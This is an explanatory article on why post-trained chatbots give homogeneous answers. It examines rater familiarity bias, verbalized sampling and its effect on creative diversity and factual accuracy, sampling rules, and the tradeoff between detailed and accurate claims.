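Zhang and colleagues trace much of the sameness in chatbots' answers to the human ratings that companies use in post-training. Psychologists have found that people tend to like familiar, easily processed text and to judge it more truthful. Raters may therefore prefer the more conventional of two equally good responses.

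To test this, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a public collection of rated answers. Both responses in a pair answered the same prompt and had the same rating for correctness. The researchers then modelled the overall helpfulness rating as

rating = true quality + α × log P(response | prompt) + noise,

where P is the probability under a base model, adjusted for length. If familiarity didn't matter, α would be zero. It was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, with a margin of 0.07 on each.

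Training on such ratings sharpens the model's distribution. Among equally good responses, the ideal result of the training is

P(after training) ∝ P(base model)^γ, with γ = 1 + α/β,

where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. If α is 0.6 and β is 0.3, γ is 3. Two equally good jokes with base probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 would then have probabilities of 0.77 and 0.23. This is the same sharpening of whole responses that can help models with maths problems.

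The formula applies to responses of equal quality, so it doesn't imply that training favours familiar false claims over less familiar true ones. But a rater who can't tell which of two dates is right may rate both as equally correct and prefer the more familiar one. This preference could contribute to the increase in confident errors during post-training. The HelpSteer data can't confirm this, since the ratings record only what people believed to be correct.

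Preference ratings can't fully explain the loss of variety either. Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of poems by the 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 at successive stages of training. Their score, which is 100% minus the average similarity in meaning between two poems, was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after training on example answers and 10.8% after training on preferences. More than two-thirds of the loss came before any preference training. Confident errors in the smaller Tülu 3 also began to rise during training on example answers.

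Models are sometimes more varied than people. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) compared how often two answers to the same prompt match for models and for people. For three of four small models, answers to survey questions matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people's did. For programming problems, the paper compared how similar the programs were, and the ratio of model to human similarity ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. A ratio below 1 means a model's solutions varied more than people's, so asking that model for more variety would move it further from human behaviour.

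### How verbalized sampling works

Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, a prompt that asks for five responses, each with a numerical probability. The prompt tells the model to sample at random, either from the full distribution or from its "tails", where each response must have a probability below 0.10.

The reasoning is that a post-trained model asked for one joke keeps returning the same most likely joke, while the most likely reply to a request for several jokes is a set whose members can differ. Asking for probabilities should also encourage the model to reproduce the range of answers in its original training text.

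The researchers tested this idea with the names of US states. They compared the probabilities that models stated for each name with how often it occurs in a large collection of web pages. The gap, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (0 for identical distributions), was 0.12 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 0.13 for GPT-4.1, compared with 0.44 for a list that gave every state equal probability. The stated probabilities therefore tracked how often people write each name. They didn't measure correctness, since "Wyoming" is as correct an answer as "New York".

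The table shows average diversity scores for creative writing across the models tested, on the same scale as the poems above.

| Task | One response at a time | Plain list of five | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4% | 18.3% | 21.9% |
| Stories | 22.2% | 29.6% | 34.7% |
| Jokes | 30.0% | 58.8% | 62.5% |

Most of the improvement came from asking for a list. Adding probabilities accounted for about a tenth of the gain for jokes and two-fifths for stories. Quality, as graded by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, fell by 1 to 3 points out of 100.

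From the opening "Without a goodbye," ordinary prompting produced three sample stories about a woman named Elara disappearing. Elara is a name that phrase-banning samplers block. Verbalized sampling produced stories about an email from a friend, the last star going out and a DJ's collapse.

In *PRISM*, a separate group (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on two sets of story-writing tasks, using two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They found similar gains in diversity, of 11 to 15 points, and quality rose by 1 to 7 points. These scores are good evidence about fiction, but fiction contains few facts to check.

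### The test on questions with one right answer

Zhang and colleagues also tested factual accuracy, using 300 questions from SimpleQA and nine models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and o3. They collected five answers to each question with every method. In the first column of results, only the top answer counts, which is the one with the highest stated probability, or the first one if no probabilities were stated. In the second, a question counts as correct if any of the five answers is correct.

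| Prompt | Top answer right | Any of five right |
|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 31.0% | 43.0% |
| One answer, after reasoning | 34.2% | 47.3% |
| Plain list of five | 31.3% | 43.8% |
| Verbalized sampling | 32.9% | 44.8% |
| Verbalized sampling, after reasoning | 34.8% | 48.5% |

The researchers conclude that verbalized sampling doesn't reduce accuracy, which seems right for the top answer. Compared with asking for one answer, it raised accuracy in seven models, with the largest gain in Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 18.3% to 25.0%. Accuracy stayed at 44.0% in GPT-4.1 and fell from 41.6% to 38.1% in Qwen3-235B.

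There is little reason to think verbalized sampling improves factual recall. With 300 questions, a score near 30% has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so most of the changes in individual models could be due to chance. The averages in the table also don't match the reported scores for each model. Averaging those scores gives 32.1% for ordinary prompting and 33.4% for verbalized sampling, which reduces the gain from 1.9 points to 1.3. Asking the model to reason first helped more than verbalized sampling did.

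More importantly, a person looking for variety would skip the top answer. The table allows a rough estimate of how often the other four are right. Suppose that the five answers to each question are all different, so at most one can be right. The top answer is right for 32.9% of questions, and one of the other four is right for another 11.9%, or about 3% each. Picking one of the five at random would give the right answer only 9% of the time, compared with 31% for ordinary prompting. The true figure would be higher if the model sometimes repeated the right answer in the list.

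The version that asks for responses from the tails should be even riskier. If the stated probabilities were calibrated, answers with a probability below 0.10 would be right less than a tenth of the time on questions of this kind.

A verbalized list could still help someone who can check each candidate against a reliable source, but only slightly more than five separate answers to the ordinary prompt would. The list included a right answer 44.8% of the time, and the five separate answers did 43.0% of the time.

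### Questions with many right answers

The trade-off looks very different when a question has many right answers. Zhang and colleagues used 40 questions with at least 20 right answers each, such as "Name a US state". They collected 100 answers per question, and the list prompts asked for 20 at a time.

| Prompt | Share of right answers found | Share of responses that were right |
|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 10% | 100% |
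| Plain list | 64% | 96% |
| Verbalized sampling | 67% | 96% |

For a question with 50 right answers, these averages would mean finding about 33 of them instead of 5, with 4 wrong responses in every 100. Many users would accept that trade-off. The questions were easy, though, and needed no specialist knowledge. A model asked for 20 winners of an obscure prize might run out of correct names and start giving false ones, so the error rate could be much higher.

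The stated probabilities contribute little here, and a later comparison suggests they may not help at all. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a simple request for all possible answers. They used 23 questions with a fixed set of right answers, such as the days of the week, and 92 open-ended ones, such as a request for a joke. The table shows coverage after 50 answers.

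| Prompt | Fixed answers, Llama 8B | Fixed answers, GPT-4o | Open-ended, Llama 8B | Open-ended, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List all answers | 88.6% | 89.8% | 10.0% | 11.0% |
| List all, with probabilities | 89.8% | 84.3% | 9.2% | 8.7% |
| Verbalized sampling's own instruction | 79.2% | 68.6% | 9.1% | 7.3% |

The simple request did best in three of the four columns and was 1.3 points behind in the fourth. The request in the last row was in the system prompt (a separate set of standing instructions), which may explain part of its lower coverage. A plain list request in the system prompt did about as badly or worse.

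Coverage measures how many valid answers a model finds and does not separately penalize errors. Suppose two 50-item lists of US states include the same 45 states, but the first also has 5 Canadian provinces and the second repeats 5 of the states. Both cover 90% of the states, but only the first contains false answers. For the open-ended questions, coverage also depends on quality scores from a program trained to predict people's preferences, which does not check facts.

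Liu and colleagues also found that the quality score declined as a list went on. On questions taken from real chatbot conversations, answers from randomly chosen models averaged 4.9 out of 10 when the prompt asked for one answer and 3.7 when it asked for all of them. On the 92 open-ended questions, answers in the lists were also about two-thirds shorter. Shorter answers usually contain fewer claims, so comparing errors per answer would make long lists look more accurate than they are.

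### Valid and invalid alternatives

A list prompt can produce less common answers, and so can flattening the distribution. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied where the probability goes in 14 models when sampling rules are used to increase variety. They found two problems.

The first is that valid tokens don't reliably rank above invalid ones. To test a token, the researchers added it to the text, let the model finish by greedy decoding, and had another model judge the result's grammar, sense and overall validity. In a story-writing task with a Qwen model, valid and invalid tokens were mixed together far down the ranking. Any rule that keeps only the top tokens must therefore lose some valid ones or admit some invalid ones. Larger models did only slightly better.

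Small losses at each choice compound over a text. Suppose a text can branch at ten points, and at each one a rule keeps 80% of the valid tokens, while 95% of the tokens it keeps are valid. By the end, only 11% of the valid texts remain reachable, and a text built by picking at random, with equal probability, among the kept tokens has a 60% chance of being valid.

To estimate how much the mixed ranking reduces variety, the researchers restricted the first two steps to tokens judged valid. This gave a diversity score of 0.40, compared with 0.33 for top-k, the best ordinary rule. They had tuned the ordinary rules to produce the most diverse output they could while keeping at least 80% of it valid. The scores varied widely between prompts, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

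The second problem is that a few valid answers have most of the probability, and a long tail of other tokens shares the rest. For example, GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city. When the researchers asked a smaller model for random digits, raising the temperature made some rare valid sequences more likely, but the total probability of invalid output grew much faster.

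Naming US states was an exception to the first problem. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ranked the valid tokens above all others. A rule given only the number of valid next tokens could produce every state about equally often without errors. The ordinary rules did worse because they had no information about where the valid tokens ended.

This suggests why a prompt can work better than a high temperature on such questions. After a list that already contains California and Texas, "Wyoming" can be a probable next item, so the model doesn't need a flatter distribution to reach it. In the test with easy lists, 96% of responses were right, which fits this explanation, although Banayeeanzade and colleagues compared sampling rules, not prompts. Their judgements of stories also concern acceptability, and an acceptable sentence can be false.

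### Specific claims are riskier than vague ones

People who ask for less generic text often want more detail. Anyone born in March 1934 was born in the 1930s, so the vaguer claim is true whenever the specific one is. Its chance of being true is therefore at least as high:

P(born in the 1930s) ≥ P(born in March 1934).

This applies only when one claim implies the other. "Edison patented the telephone" is a more familiar kind of mistake than "Gray patented the telephone", but it is no vaguer or truer.

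The inequality also concerns the probability that a claim is true, which can differ from the probability of its wording. Biographies usually give exact dates, so a model may assign a higher probability to "in March 1934" than to "in the 1930s". Steering the model away from probable wording could then make its claims vaguer and more likely to be true.

Asking for detail can lower accuracy and still give the reader more information. Suppose a model gives the birth dates of ten people born in the twentieth century, and gets 95% of decades and 60% of months right. Suppose also that each of the century's 1,200 months is equally likely in advance. A correct decade narrows the possibilities by a factor of 10, which provides log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits of information. A correct month provides log₂ 1,200 ≈ 10.2 bits.

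| Request | Accuracy | False claims per ten people | Correct information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decade of birth | 95% | 0.5 | 32 bits |
| Month of birth | 60% | 4 | 61 bits |

The request for months nearly doubles the correct information but produces eight times as many false claims. Which is better depends on the cost of an error. Let a correct decade be worth 1 point and a correct month 3.1, in proportion to their information, and let any false claim cost c points. Asking for the month is better when

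0.60 × 3.1 − 0.40c > 0.95 − 0.05c,

which means that c must be below about 2.6. A quiz player would ask for the month, while someone writing an obituary would need to check it or settle for the decade.

Grading can exaggerate the harm. If someone was born in April 1934, "March 1934" is false, but a reader who concludes only that the person was born in the 1930s is right. A test that marks the whole answer wrong scores it the same as "March 1834".

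A model could also choose its level of detail according to its uncertainty. Suppose that of ten sampled answers, three are March 1934, two are other months in 1934, four are other years in the 1930s and one is 1941. The month then has 30% support, the year 50% and the decade 90%. A program that required 75% support would answer "in the 1930s", which is more informative than "I don't know". But like other methods based on agreement between samples, this method can't catch a false month that every sample repeats.

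### Asking for livelier prose about real things

A model asked to avoid clichés can change the wording or the content. Suppose a draft describes Alexander Graham Bell as "a visionary who changed the world". The model could replace this with a fresher phrase that makes the same vague claim, or it could write that Bell received US patent 174,465 on 7 March 1876. The patent sentence is true and much less generic, but the model could get the number or the date wrong. If it recalls each correctly 90% of the time, independently, it gets both right only 81% of the time.

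The same ambiguity affects requests for an unconventional answer. A model asked for an unconventional answer about the boiling point of water at sea level could say "373 kelvin", which states the correct temperature in an unusual way, or give a different temperature, which would be wrong. Historians defend many explanations for the fall of the Roman Empire, so an unusual answer to that question can still be reasonable.

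A persona can change what counts as a good answer. A model asked to write as a Victorian doctor may recommend bleeding a patient, which suits the character and would work in a novel but would be a dangerous error in a health leaflet.

The judges who scored verbalized sampling on creative writing rated fiction, so their scores don't measure how often models add false details when asked for livelier factual prose. A fair test would give a model the same subjects with and without that request, then count the true and false claims in each version. It would also include a version where the prompt supplies the facts and asks only for new wording. If the request increased errors only when the facts weren't supplied, the added details would be the likely cause, and users could avoid most of the harm by supplying the facts.
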